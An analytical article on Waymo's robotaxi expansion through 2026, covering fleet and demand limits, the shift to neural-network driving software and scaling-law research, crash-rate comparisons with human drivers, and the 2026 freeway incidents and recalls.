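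Waymo needed more cars to give more rides, but fleet growth cannot explain the whole rise. The company had about 600 vehicles in 2020 and 3,871 in June 2026, about six and a half times as many. Its weekly rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026 alone. Unless the fleet shrank after 2020, rides per car must have risen by at least half in that time. Cars that had been testing, or waiting for one of a limited number of approved riders, could now serve anyone nearby.

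New vehicle models have mattered less so far. The Ojai, a van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds and Waymo equips with its driving system, entered public service in 2026. Waymo had only about 300 of them when it opened the Ojai to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). Waymo is also preparing to add a Hyundai model. If cars were holding the company back, these vehicles should bring a new burst of growth in 2027.

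### Demand

For most of the period, more people wanted rides than Waymo chose to admit. Nearly 150,000 people in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston rode by invitation before Waymo opened those services to everyone in August 2026. In San Francisco, where Cruise had been Waymo's only rival, Waymo's ride count barely changed in the month after Cruise stopped (56,499 in October 2023 and 56,905 in November). If demand had been limiting the number of rides, it should have risen at once as some of Cruise's customers switched to Waymo.

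The share of requests that Waymo fulfilled is a weaker test. It stayed at about 95% in every quarter of 2025 while requests grew rapidly, so supply and demand must have grown together. The measure also leaves out anyone who opened the app, saw a long wait or a high price, and called an Uber instead. In June 2026, Waymo began selling a membership with priority pickups for $29.99 a month (Waymo, 2026), and priority pickups only make sense if riders sometimes have to wait.

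Uber and Lyft together give about 25 to 27 million rides a month in California, according to Donnelly, so Waymo's September record was about 6% of their total. But the summer of 2026 was the first time Waymo's cars, mileage and territory all grew in California while its rides did not. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in one quarter. Waymo may have been training some of those cars in new territory, and others may have been in the wrong place while the freeways were closed to them. Still, a company that is short of cars does not usually have that many driving without a customer, so by then the limit on rides in California was more likely demand, at Waymo's prices and travel times, than the supply of cars.

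## How Waymo's driving software changed

Waymo attributes its faster launches to software that carries over from one city to the next. Since 2009, its engineers have replaced much of their hand-written code with trained neural networks, first in perception and later in prediction and planning. If the cars' driving ever improved suddenly, one of these changes is the most likely cause.

### Recognizing pedestrians

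Google's first cars already used some machine learning. Dolgov recalls decision trees and hand-designed image features, much like those of the early ImageNet contestants, in the interview *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024). Sacha Arnoud, Waymo's head of perception, said in a 2018 MIT lecture (*Sacha Arnoud, Director of Engineering, Waymo*) that deep learning was not yet available to the team in 2009 and 2010.

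Waymo's driving software changed soon after AlexNet. According to Waymo's *Google I/O Recap* (2018), the self-driving car engineers worked with Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and cut the error rate for pedestrian detection 100-fold "within a matter of months." In Waymo's *EmTech Digital Recap* (2019), Dolgov also gave a factor of about 100 and linked the improvement to the rise of deep learning around 2012 and 2013, but he called the task pedestrian classification.

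These are different tasks, since classification only labels objects that the system has already found. Neither account specifies the test data, the starting error rate, or whether the errors were missed pedestrians, false alarms or both. A 100-fold cut means halving the errors 6.6 times, about ten times as many halvings as AlexNet achieved in the 2012 contest.

A new network can raise far fewer false alarms without missing fewer pedestrians. Suppose a system finds 95% of pedestrians and raises one false alarm in every ten pictures. If a new network still finds 95% but raises one false alarm in every 1,000 pictures, its false-alarm rate is 100 times lower, but the car misses the same 5% of pedestrians.

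Public tests showed much smaller gains. *Learning Complexity-Aware Cascades for Deep Pedestrian Detection* (2015) describes a detector that runs quick checks first and a deep network last. On a standard benchmark from Caltech, it beat the best earlier detector by 7 points and the best earlier deep network by 11. So for about three years after AlexNet, the best deep pedestrian detector trailed the best detector of any kind. Google's gain may well have been real, since its engineers had their own data and its cars had lidar, but outsiders can't tell how large it was by a public measure.

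A 100-fold gain on one task also does little for the car's overall reliability if other faults are more common. If mistakes about pedestrians caused 10% of serious failures, cutting them 100-fold would raise the distance between failures by only 11%. Engineers also had to run the network on the car's own computers, because the car cannot wait for an answer from a distant data center. Arnoud dated the first deep network that worked within those limits to a 2014 paper.

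### Treating traffic like a language

Waymo's engineers tried to extend the same kind of network from perception to prediction and planning, with what Dolgov called "interesting but limited success." He credits the next advance to the transformer, a 2017 network design that learns which earlier items in a sequence matter for the next one and that chatbots use to continue a text. Waymo used it to predict what other road users would do, plan the car's path and generate traffic in simulations.

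By January 2019, machine learning had a key role in nearly every part of the system, including choosing the car's next move, according to Waymo's *AutoML* (2019). This doesn't show how much of the driving the trained models controlled. The cars that began the public driverless service in 2020 still relied on many small models, Dolgov told Cheeky Pint.

In 2023 Waymo researchers presented MotionLM, which predicts traffic much as a language model predicts text. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with the same basic design. The model receives the recent movements of every road user in the scene, the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights. For each road user, it then picks a motion token, which represents a small change from carrying on as before. Each token covers half a second.

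Take the cyclist waiting behind the delivery van. The model may pick a token that moves the cyclist slightly left. It adds this to the record, along with everyone else's tokens, and picks the next set. The car behind the cyclist is now more likely to brake. If S is the scene and A1, A2 and so on are the sets of tokens for successive half seconds, the probability of a whole future is

p(A1, …, AT | S) = p(A1 | S) × p(A2 | A1, S) × … × p(AT | A1, …, AT−1, S)

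Running the model many times produces many possible futures. The cyclist swings out in some and brakes in others. The share of runs in which an event happens is an estimate of its probability.

A planner can work the same way if the model also receives the car's route and picks tokens for the car alone. But a model that has only copied human drivers has little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and a small error can carry it into a position no human driver got into. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that this is one reason imitation is not enough. Waymo also trains the software in simulation, rewarding good driving and penalizing bad driving.

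### Research models and the software in the cars

Waymo built another research model, EMMA, to test how well a general model could drive. The company trained a vision-language model to produce a path for the car instead of text. Dolgov said this kind of system drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but is orders of magnitude short of what driverless operation needs. He thinks it might be enough for driver assistance.

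Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its present scale. Some rivals, including Tesla, use such systems. Waymo's network is trained like an end-to-end model, with an error in the final path adjusting every layer, but it must also produce explicit lists of objects and lanes so that other software can check a path against them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

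The current system starts with the Waymo Foundation Model, a large network that learns how the physical world and traffic work. Waymo adapts it into three "teachers": a driver, a simulator and a critic that judges driving. All three are too big for everyday use, so Waymo uses each one to train a smaller "student," a process called distillation. The student version of the driver runs in the car. Dolgov and Waymo's engineers have found that training a huge model and distilling it gives a better small model than training the small one directly.

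| System | What it does | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| MotionLM | Predicts road users' movements as tokens | Published research |
| EMMA | Turns camera images into a path | Published research |
| Foundation model and teachers | Train the smaller models | Outside the car |
| Student driver | Drives | In the car |
| Validation layer | Checks each proposed path | In the car |
| Simulator and critic | Create and grade test drives | Outside the car |
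| Waymo World Model | Generates simulated camera and lidar data | Outside the car |

The Waymo World Model came out in February 2026. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large video collection and generates interactive scenes. An engineer can type a request for snow on the Golden Gate Bridge or an elephant in the road, or turn ordinary dashcam footage into a scene with lidar data. Engineers can therefore simulate situations no Waymo car has encountered, as long as they think to ask for them. Dolgov pointed out that a simulator can produce bizarre events, and that engineers need to know how often such events would happen on real roads before using them to judge safety.

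Waymo also improves the driver with its own driverless trips. The critic flags a poor maneuver, software generates better alternatives, and the driver trains on them. Engineers test the new version in simulation before it goes into the cars. For years Waymo learned mostly from human driving, but it wrote in December 2025 that its driverless miles far exceeded its human-driven miles.

Dolgov told Cheeky Pint about an ability that surprised him. A Waymo in San Francisco was passing a bus that partly blocked its lane, and the Waymo slowed and moved wider for a pedestrian hidden behind the bus. At first he thought the log must be wrong. Laser pulses had passed under the bus and returned a faint, noisy trace of the person's moving feet, which the network had learned to recognize. We can't tell from one log how often the cars manage this.

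### What more computation buys

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo tested whether prediction and planning follow scaling laws, as language models do. Their data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers with the car's automation off. They cut the recordings into 30-second pieces and made 541 million training examples. In each example, the model received five seconds of traffic data and predicted the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

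The team trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven computation budgets. A given budget can train a large model on few examples or a small model on many. For each budget, the team plotted loss against model size and took the bottom of the resulting U-shaped curve as the best size. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, where C is the computation budget.

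With ten times the computation, the model should be about 4.3 times as large and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues say model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as the data, since the exponent for model size (0.63) is roughly 1.5 times the exponent for data (0.44). Given the uncertainty in the two exponents, the ratio could be between about 1.1 and 1.9.

The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than the best language models trained with the same computation. The researchers suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a huge number of examples to be trained on enough unusual ones. Small models suit Waymo because they can run quickly on a car's computer.

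At the best size for each budget, the loss fell smoothly as computation rose:

L(C) = a × C^(−k) + L∞

Here a and k are positive constants and L∞ is a floor that more computation cannot remove. Some of the floor may come from people's unpredictability. The researchers suspect that limited data, overlapping examples and the simplified description of each scene also contribute.

The part of the loss above the floor halves whenever computation grows by a factor of 2^(1/k). The table gives that factor for several exponents, chosen for illustration:

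| Exponent k | Computation for one halving | Two halvings | Three halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 16× | 64× |
| 0.2 | 32× | 1,024× | 32,768× |
| 0.1 | 1,024× | about 1 million× | about 1 billion× |

Each halving of the loss above the floor multiplies the computation needed by the same factor, so each one takes far more computation than the last. The floor also limits how much each halving lowers the total loss. If the loss is 1.0 and the floor is 0.6, the first halving lowers the total only to 0.8, and the second lowers it to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.2, that 30% improvement takes about 1,000 times the computation.

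Earlier studies had often found that a lower loss did not lead to better driving, so Baniodeh and colleagues trained the models a little further to plan the car's own path and had them drive in simulation. The model generated 128 possible paths and chose one close to the others, favoring paths that made more progress. It followed that path for a tenth of a second, then repeated the process. Some simulated road users reacted to the car, and others replayed recorded movements.

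The study counted a 30-second drive as a failure if the car collided, or if it went much farther or much less far than the human driver had. Failures and loss both fell smoothly as the training budget grew. This is the study's most important result for a robotaxi company because it links the loss to a rough measure of driving. But many of these failures may have been harmless, since driving more slowly than a human is rarely dangerous. The study also doesn't report miles between serious crashes.

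In *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo told developers that they can now "begin to know with certainty" that better and larger data and models improve performance. But the researchers considered the range of their budgets, a little more than a factor of 100, too narrow to establish that simulated driving follows a power law.

An outside team reached the limits of larger models sooner because it had less data. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained similar models on the driving data that Waymo shares with researchers. When they increased model size from 5.3 million to 11.6 million parameters, the loss fell from 1.43 to 1.37 on the training examples but rose slightly on new examples, from 1.48 to 1.49, because the larger model was memorizing its training data. Larger models therefore help only when there is enough data to train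 them.

Baniodeh and colleagues tried using the movement of other vehicles, which Waymo's sensors had already recorded, as extra data. Ten miles of other vehicles' driving was as useful as two or three miles driven by a Waymo employee.

### Smooth curves and calendar time

Under a scaling law, error falls smoothly as computation increases, but it can still drop suddenly over time if a company adds a lot of computation at once. Suppose k is 0.2 and the error has no floor. A company that doubles its computation every year halves its error every five years, but one that buys 32 times as much computation in a single year halves its error in that year.

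Dolgov is more pessimistic than Karpathy about how much work each extra "nine" of reliability takes. He told Cheeky Pint that, by the usual engineering rule of thumb, each one takes ten times as much work as the last. In that case, error is inversely proportional to total effort, as in the table's first row, and a team of constant size needs twice as long for each doubling of reliability as for the one before. Arnoud made the same point in his lecture, saying that the first 90% of the technology takes only 10% of the time.

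A change of method, by contrast, can lower the whole curve at once. The new method may also do worse than the old one while data are scarce and overtake it later.

### Dating a step at Waymo

Dolgov made the clearest claim of a sudden change when he told Cheeky Pint that the move from the fourth generation of Waymo's system to the fifth was "the big discontinuous jump." The fourth generation ran on Pacifica minivans, used many small models, and focused mostly on Chandler. For the fifth, Waymo built the system around trained models, installed new hardware, and collected data all over the United States. It then chose to deploy in the hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix.

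This puts the change between the Chandler tests and August 2021, when Waymo began giving San Francisco residents rides. But several things changed at once, and Dolgov gave no failure rate for either generation. Waymo's disengagement rate rose in 2021, though new vehicles and harder streets could explain that. The public record shows when Waymo's design and ambitions changed, but it does not establish whether reliability improved suddenly. Waymo could find out by running both generations' software through the same simulated scenes.

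Waymo's engineers have also described more gradual change. Thirumalai told Axios that the company shifted to larger models gradually, "riding the AI wave," and that there was no silver bullet. In Michigan Engineering's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025), Dolgov said his team's confidence grew through a series of milestones "rather than a single eureka moment." That statement is compatible with his later interview, where he was talking about software rather than confidence. Waymo also has a commercial reason to emphasize slow, difficult progress, because rivals who found a shortcut would erase its head start.

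Waymo's foundation model came too late to explain the first boom in rides. California rides more than tripled between April and August 2024. That October, Waymo (2024) quoted its head of research, Drago Anguelov, as saying there was "an opportunity to build" such a model. By December 2025 the company described the model as the basis of the driver, the simulator and the critic. Dolgov was already recommending large models and distillation in August 2024, however, so some of the approach is older.

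Dolgov gives several reasons for the faster expansion since 2020. The fifth generation learned from many places instead of one suburb. An improvement to the foundation model now carries over to the driver, the simulator and the critic together, so it can fix many rare situations at once. Vision-language models bring general knowledge, so the car can handle some situations after few or no driving examples. In one of Waymo's examples, a vehicle is burning ahead while the lane beside it is clear, and the vision-language model suggests another route. Launching a city also takes far fewer manual steps than it did five years ago. Dolgov said Waymo took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to its fourth city with outside riders, and then opened four cities in one day.

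These reasons are plausible and consistent with the shrinking wait between a city's first driverless cars and its public service. But they come from Waymo itself, which gives no measurement of how much each contributed.

### Entering a new city without new demonstrations

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, independent researchers Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate human drivers in Boston, then tested it in a simulated Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The model reached its goal in 42% of scenes.

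The usual remedy is to train on recordings of local drivers. The Oxford-led team instead built a simulator from Singapore's lane maps, speed limits and traffic density, and filled it with copies of the Boston model, which learned by driving among each other. Each copy earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Because such a system might learn to score well while driving in ways no human would, the researchers also penalized it for deviating from the original Boston model. Success rose to over 90%, and the simulated driving became more like recorded Singapore traffic.

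The change of method produced a large gain with no new human driving. This suggests that much of the difference between cities lies in the map and the traffic rules, which a company can obtain cheaply. But each scene lasted only nine seconds. At 25 mph a car covers about 110 yards in that time, so one failure in ten scenes would mean a failure roughly every 0.6 miles. The test also skipped perception, because the simulator gave each car the positions of the others.

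Waymo still collects local data. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that the company could not simply put its San Francisco driver on the streets of London, although he thought driving on the other side of the road was fairly easy for a computer. Winter is harder, because snow and ice affect everything from the sensors, which need heating and cleaning, to control of the car on slippery roads.

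## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo reports that its driverless cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An early comparison at 7.1 million miles showed a similar reduction of 80%.

### Building a human benchmark

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 in its benchmark for human drivers. Waymo counts every crash in which its car was hit or hit something while in traffic, whoever was at fault.

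The human crash rate is harder to get. Waymo calculates it from state police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and including only passenger vehicles. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a robotaxi fleet usually contributes one vehicle to each crash. In 2022, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the 1.9 figure would make its record look almost twice as bad as it is.

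Many crashes also go unreported. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo therefore divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. It does not adjust its own count, because NHTSA requires robotaxi companies to report every crash with an alleged injury. Waymo does not correct the police figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

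The last adjustment accounts for where in each city the cars drive. Robotaxis spend most of their time in dense districts, where all drivers crash more often. Since October 2024, Waymo has divided each city into cells of about half a square mile and weighted the human crash rate by its own mileage in each cell. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), this raised the human benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with 0.7 injury crashes per million miles is 76% below the first benchmark and 82% below the second. The adjustment is reasonable, but it shows that a choice of method can change the result as much as several years of driving have.

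### Who measured what

Waymo's own researchers wrote the studies at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles and published both in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarizes them. The earlier study found that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The later one split crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In June 2025, Waymo dropped the police-reported comparison from its main web page, saying that California's police records miss many minor crashes. The reason is sound, but the change also removed the measure on which Waymo's lead was smaller.

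The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims, and several of its authors also wrote Waymo's crash studies. Claims data don't depend on whether a crash was reported to the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, as Jang (2026) recounts in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Those rates were 88% and 92% lower than the rates for human drivers in the same areas, and 86% and 90% lower than for people driving recent models with modern safety features.

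The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, paid for the most independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study accounted for unreported crashes by counting only the robotaxi crashes whose descriptions suggested that a reasonable person might have called the police, rather than by adding estimated crashes to the human total. Of 736 crashes across all companies, only 22% clearly or possibly met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these over 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had.

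In the table, the intervals marked "about" are estimates from the number of crashes or claims alone, treating the human rate as exact.

| Miles | Authors | Outcome | Fewer than human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Waymo | Injury crashes | 80% | about 50–95% |
| 25.3 million | Swiss Re and Waymo | Injury claims | 92% | about 71–99% |
| 50 million | IIHS | Police-reportable crashes | 68% | 60–75% |
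| 170.7 million | Waymo | Injury crashes | 82% | about 78–85% |
| 271.3 million | Waymo | Injury crashes | 82% | about 79–85% |
| 271.3 million | Waymo | Serious-injury or fatal crashes | 95% | about 85–99% |

Teoh and colleagues also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's figure, although their rates for both robotaxis and human drivers were less than half of Waymo's. The ratio hardly changes because discarding the robotaxis' minor crashes and adding people's unreported ones both correct for people's underreporting.

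The agreement is weaker for individual cities. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes or for the districts where Waymo drives. By their figures, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 90% fewer by Waymo's. For police-reportable crashes of all kinds, the reduction there was only 35%. Waymo does better than human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of the difference in any one city depends a good deal on the area the benchmark covers.

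The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three by the end of 2025 and still three by June 2026. The reduction rose from 92% to 95% because the cars drove another 100 million miles without another serious crash. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if the report has not arrived, so a recent crash could still be counted as serious.

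### Why the figure stayed flat

The simplest explanation is that the cars were already much safer than the average driver when Waymo began to expand, and stayed that way. The data fit this, but they don't show when the cars passed the human average, because that had already happened by the time anyone could measure it. By the yearly mileages that Teoh and colleagues cite, Waymo drove fewer than a million driverless miles in total before 2023. Human drivers would have had about three injury crashes in that distance, too few to tell a safer fleet from an average one.

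Changes in method could have hidden some later improvement. The 7.1-million-mile study came before the reweighting by district, which would have raised its 80% reduction to roughly 85%. In the other direction, Waymo broadened its definition of an injury in October 2024, when the fleet had driven only a little over 22 million miles, and added six earlier crashes. The mix of cities changed too. At the end of 2024, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, Waymo's comparison still left out Los Angeles and Austin. Los Angeles has since become a big part of the total, and Waymo's reduction there is its smallest, at 65%. Phoenix and San Francisco alone would give 85% in June 2026. On a nearly like-for-like basis, the reduction was about 85% at the start and is about the same now, though the starting figure rests on roughly four crashes.

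The cumulative total also smooths out recent change, because old miles never leave it. Subtracting the Waymo figures for the end of 2025 from those for June 2026 isolates the newest driving:

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, to end of 2025 | Injury crashes per million miles, January–June 2026 | Crashes in January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 12 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.77 | 0.48 | 14 |
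| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 | 24 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 | 4 |
| All four | 0.71 | 0.59 | 54 |

Waymo's crash rate fell in every city, by 18% overall. With only 54 crashes, chance would produce a fall that large about one time in eight. The human benchmark for the new miles fell by nearly as much, from 3.9 to about 3.3, so Waymo's rate on those miles alone was again 82% below the benchmark. Either the cars spread into quieter districts, which would also be easier for human drivers, or Waymo revised its human data between releases. Neither explanation fits the idea that harder roads hid a large improvement, at least in 2026.

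Crashes caused by other people's mistakes obscure improvements in Waymo's software. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes. If Waymo halved the number of crashes its own software causes, the total would fall by only about 8%, which no study of this size could detect. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, 88 of about 183. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars ran into someone else 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers ran into them only 40% less often. Like a demonstration ride, a crash rate therefore stops reflecting improvements in the software well before those improvements end.

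Waymo also decides when to expand. If a company releases its software in a new area once it meets a fixed safety standard, its safety record will tend to stay the same while improvements in the software go toward expansion. The stable 82% would result if steady progress had crossed a threshold and Waymo had then used the extra reliability to operate in more places. It would also result if the software had barely improved since 2023, so crash data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

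### The California series

The collision rate in Waymo's quarterly California reports changed more. It had edged up to 7.1 per 100,000 rides at the end of 2025, and was about 6.9 in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.9 in the third. Hubbard notes that the latest rate per mile is the lowest of the seven quarters published in this format.

The last drop, from 291 collisions to 201 on more miles, is too big to be luck, and may be the clearest sign in the public data of a sudden improvement in Waymo's driving. But the count includes trivial scrapes, and about 41% of the collisions Waymo reports to NHTSA change each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A fleet can have fewer scrapes because it spends less time at crowded curbs, and a larger share of that quarter's miles were driven without passengers. Until another quarter or two of data confirms the improvement, the drop could reflect where the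 cars were as much as how they drove.

### Changing software and empty cars

Reimer's objection that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing while the data are collected applies especially to a cumulative total. In the insurance paper, Jang treats each release as a discontinuous change in the risk that an insurer covers, since Waymo's 2024 software differed from its 2023 software. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety feature, such as automatic braking from several manufacturers, and that recent miles dominate the total. The second point is true, since well over a third of all the miles came in the first half of 2026.

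Small changes in safety between software releases can be hard to detect in pooled data. Waymo now has about 30 injury crashes per quarter, so a release that doubled the rate would show up within months, but one that raised it by 20% could go unnoticed for a year or more.

Empty cars also bias the injury figures, because a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, while nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. In his comparison of crash types, Jang found that 44% of crashes involving an occupied driverless car caused an injury, against 14% when the car was empty. If every car had carried someone, Waymo might have had about 50% more injury crashes, and its 82% reduction in such crashes would drop to around 72%. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This suggests that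 empty seats explain only a small part of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless the empty cars add traffic.

The average human driver is also a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a robotaxi "safe." Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. Waymo's cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes as the benchmark and a twentieth as many serious ones. If "magnitudes safer" means at least ten times safer, they meet that standard only for serious crashes.

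### Where automated cars might do worse

Waymo's cars could crash less often than human drivers overall and still do worse in some kinds of crash. A 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assisted cars with 35,113 involving human drivers. It found that accidents were 5.25 times as likely for the automated group at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as likely when turning. The sample mixed robotaxis with cars that a person was supervising, so the study is weak evidence about Waymo.

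Jang's November 2026 paper compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers, which requires no mileage data and so can include every company. Jang used a language model to sort NHTSA's crash descriptions into standard types, then compared the result with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the driverless share was at most 56% of the human share. The language model classified only about 74% of crashes correctly, and Jang could not directly check its accuracy on turning crashes, so the single-vehicle finding is firmer.

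When Jang counted any crash that ended with a tow as severe, Waymo's severe backing crashes looked ten times as common as those of human drivers, and its severe sideswipes twice as common. But companies tow their own cars whenever the software can't resume driving, even after a scratch. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe backing crashes remained, sideswipes were less common than among human drivers, and no type of crash was reliably overrepresented.

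A crash type can make up a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes and still happen less often per mile. If Waymo has 68% fewer crashes overall, that share would have to be more than three times the human share before Waymo's rate was higher. The IIHS estimate for cyclist crashes, 1.19 times the human rate, was based on only three crashes and had an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Over more miles, Waymo counts nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark.

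All these comparisons exclude freeways, because Waymo had driven too little on them for a separate analysis. They also exclude the construction-zone incidents that led to California's freeway ban. Waymo says those incidents caused no collisions.

### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about six fatal crashes, which is slightly too few for a meaningful comparison.

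Waymo's category of serious injuries includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, so three would be too many to rule out that Waymo is as deadly as they are. If none of the three was fatal, the chance of such a fleet having no fatal crashes would be about one in 400. The 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are enough to show that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers only if it has had no deaths.

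Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. The first result is almost guaranteed, since software that doesn't drink or speed won't repeat a drunk or speeding driver's mistakes, so the second is more informative. Neither result covers deaths the software might cause in situations a human would have handled, and only more driving will show how common those are.

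## Waymo on freeways: launched in 2025, withdrawn twice in 2026

Waymo's comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways, which have been the least stable part of its service. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, five years after its first public driverless rides, and withdrew them twice in 2026.

### Easy miles and rare closures

An ordinary mile of freeway is easier for the software than a mile of city street. All the traffic moves the same way, the lanes are wide and well marked, and there are no cyclists, crosswalks or left turns across oncoming cars. Karpathy's perfect drive in about 2014 included highways, and Sataua notes that Waymo's cars had driven themselves on freeways for years before the company carried passengers on them.

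Speed makes a mistake much harder to undo. A car traveling at speed v that brakes at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so the distance grows with the square of the speed:

| Speed | Distance covered in one second | Distance to stop, braking hard (7 m/s²) | Distance to stop, braking gently (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 37 feet | 29 feet | 68 feet |
| 65 mph | 95 feet | 198 feet | 462 feet |

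To stop gently from 65 mph, a car must recognize a closed lane from about 150 yards away. A confused car that stops on a city street is mostly a nuisance, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous because other drivers may not expect a stationary car there. Cars usually pull onto the shoulder instead, but road crews often close that too. Remote assistance is too slow for emergencies in the city and even less useful at 65 mph.

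Closures are also rare enough that a company struggles to show it handles them reliably. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Waymo's fleet passes 500 active freeway closures a day and handles 99.95% of them correctly. A car would drive into a closed lane about once every four days. The fleet would have to pass about 60,000 closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a new version of the software fails no more than once in 20,000. That would take about four months, and engineers would probably change the software again before then.

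### Thirteen entries in the spring

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and said road authorities had planned the closures. The company restricted its freeway driving until it had made its cars and staff more aware of closures.

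On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge." Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and paused freeway rides nationwide.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on June 8, and the company filed it on June 17. Because Waymo owns all its cars, it handles a recall by reporting the defect to NHTSA and sending out new software or new limits on where the cars may go, without dealer visits. This recall covered all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported at least 13 incidents, which matches the six in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area.

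Waymo updated the software on its whole fleet between June 16 and June 29. The update was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25. Riders seem to have waited another month, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on July 29. The June date may refer to driving without passengers.

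### The second withdrawal

The problem occurred again in the fall. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The count presumably includes the three cars that California's DMV said entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5.

On November 6, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco reached a traffic break, in which Highway Patrol cars hold back all traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to pass, briefly using the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

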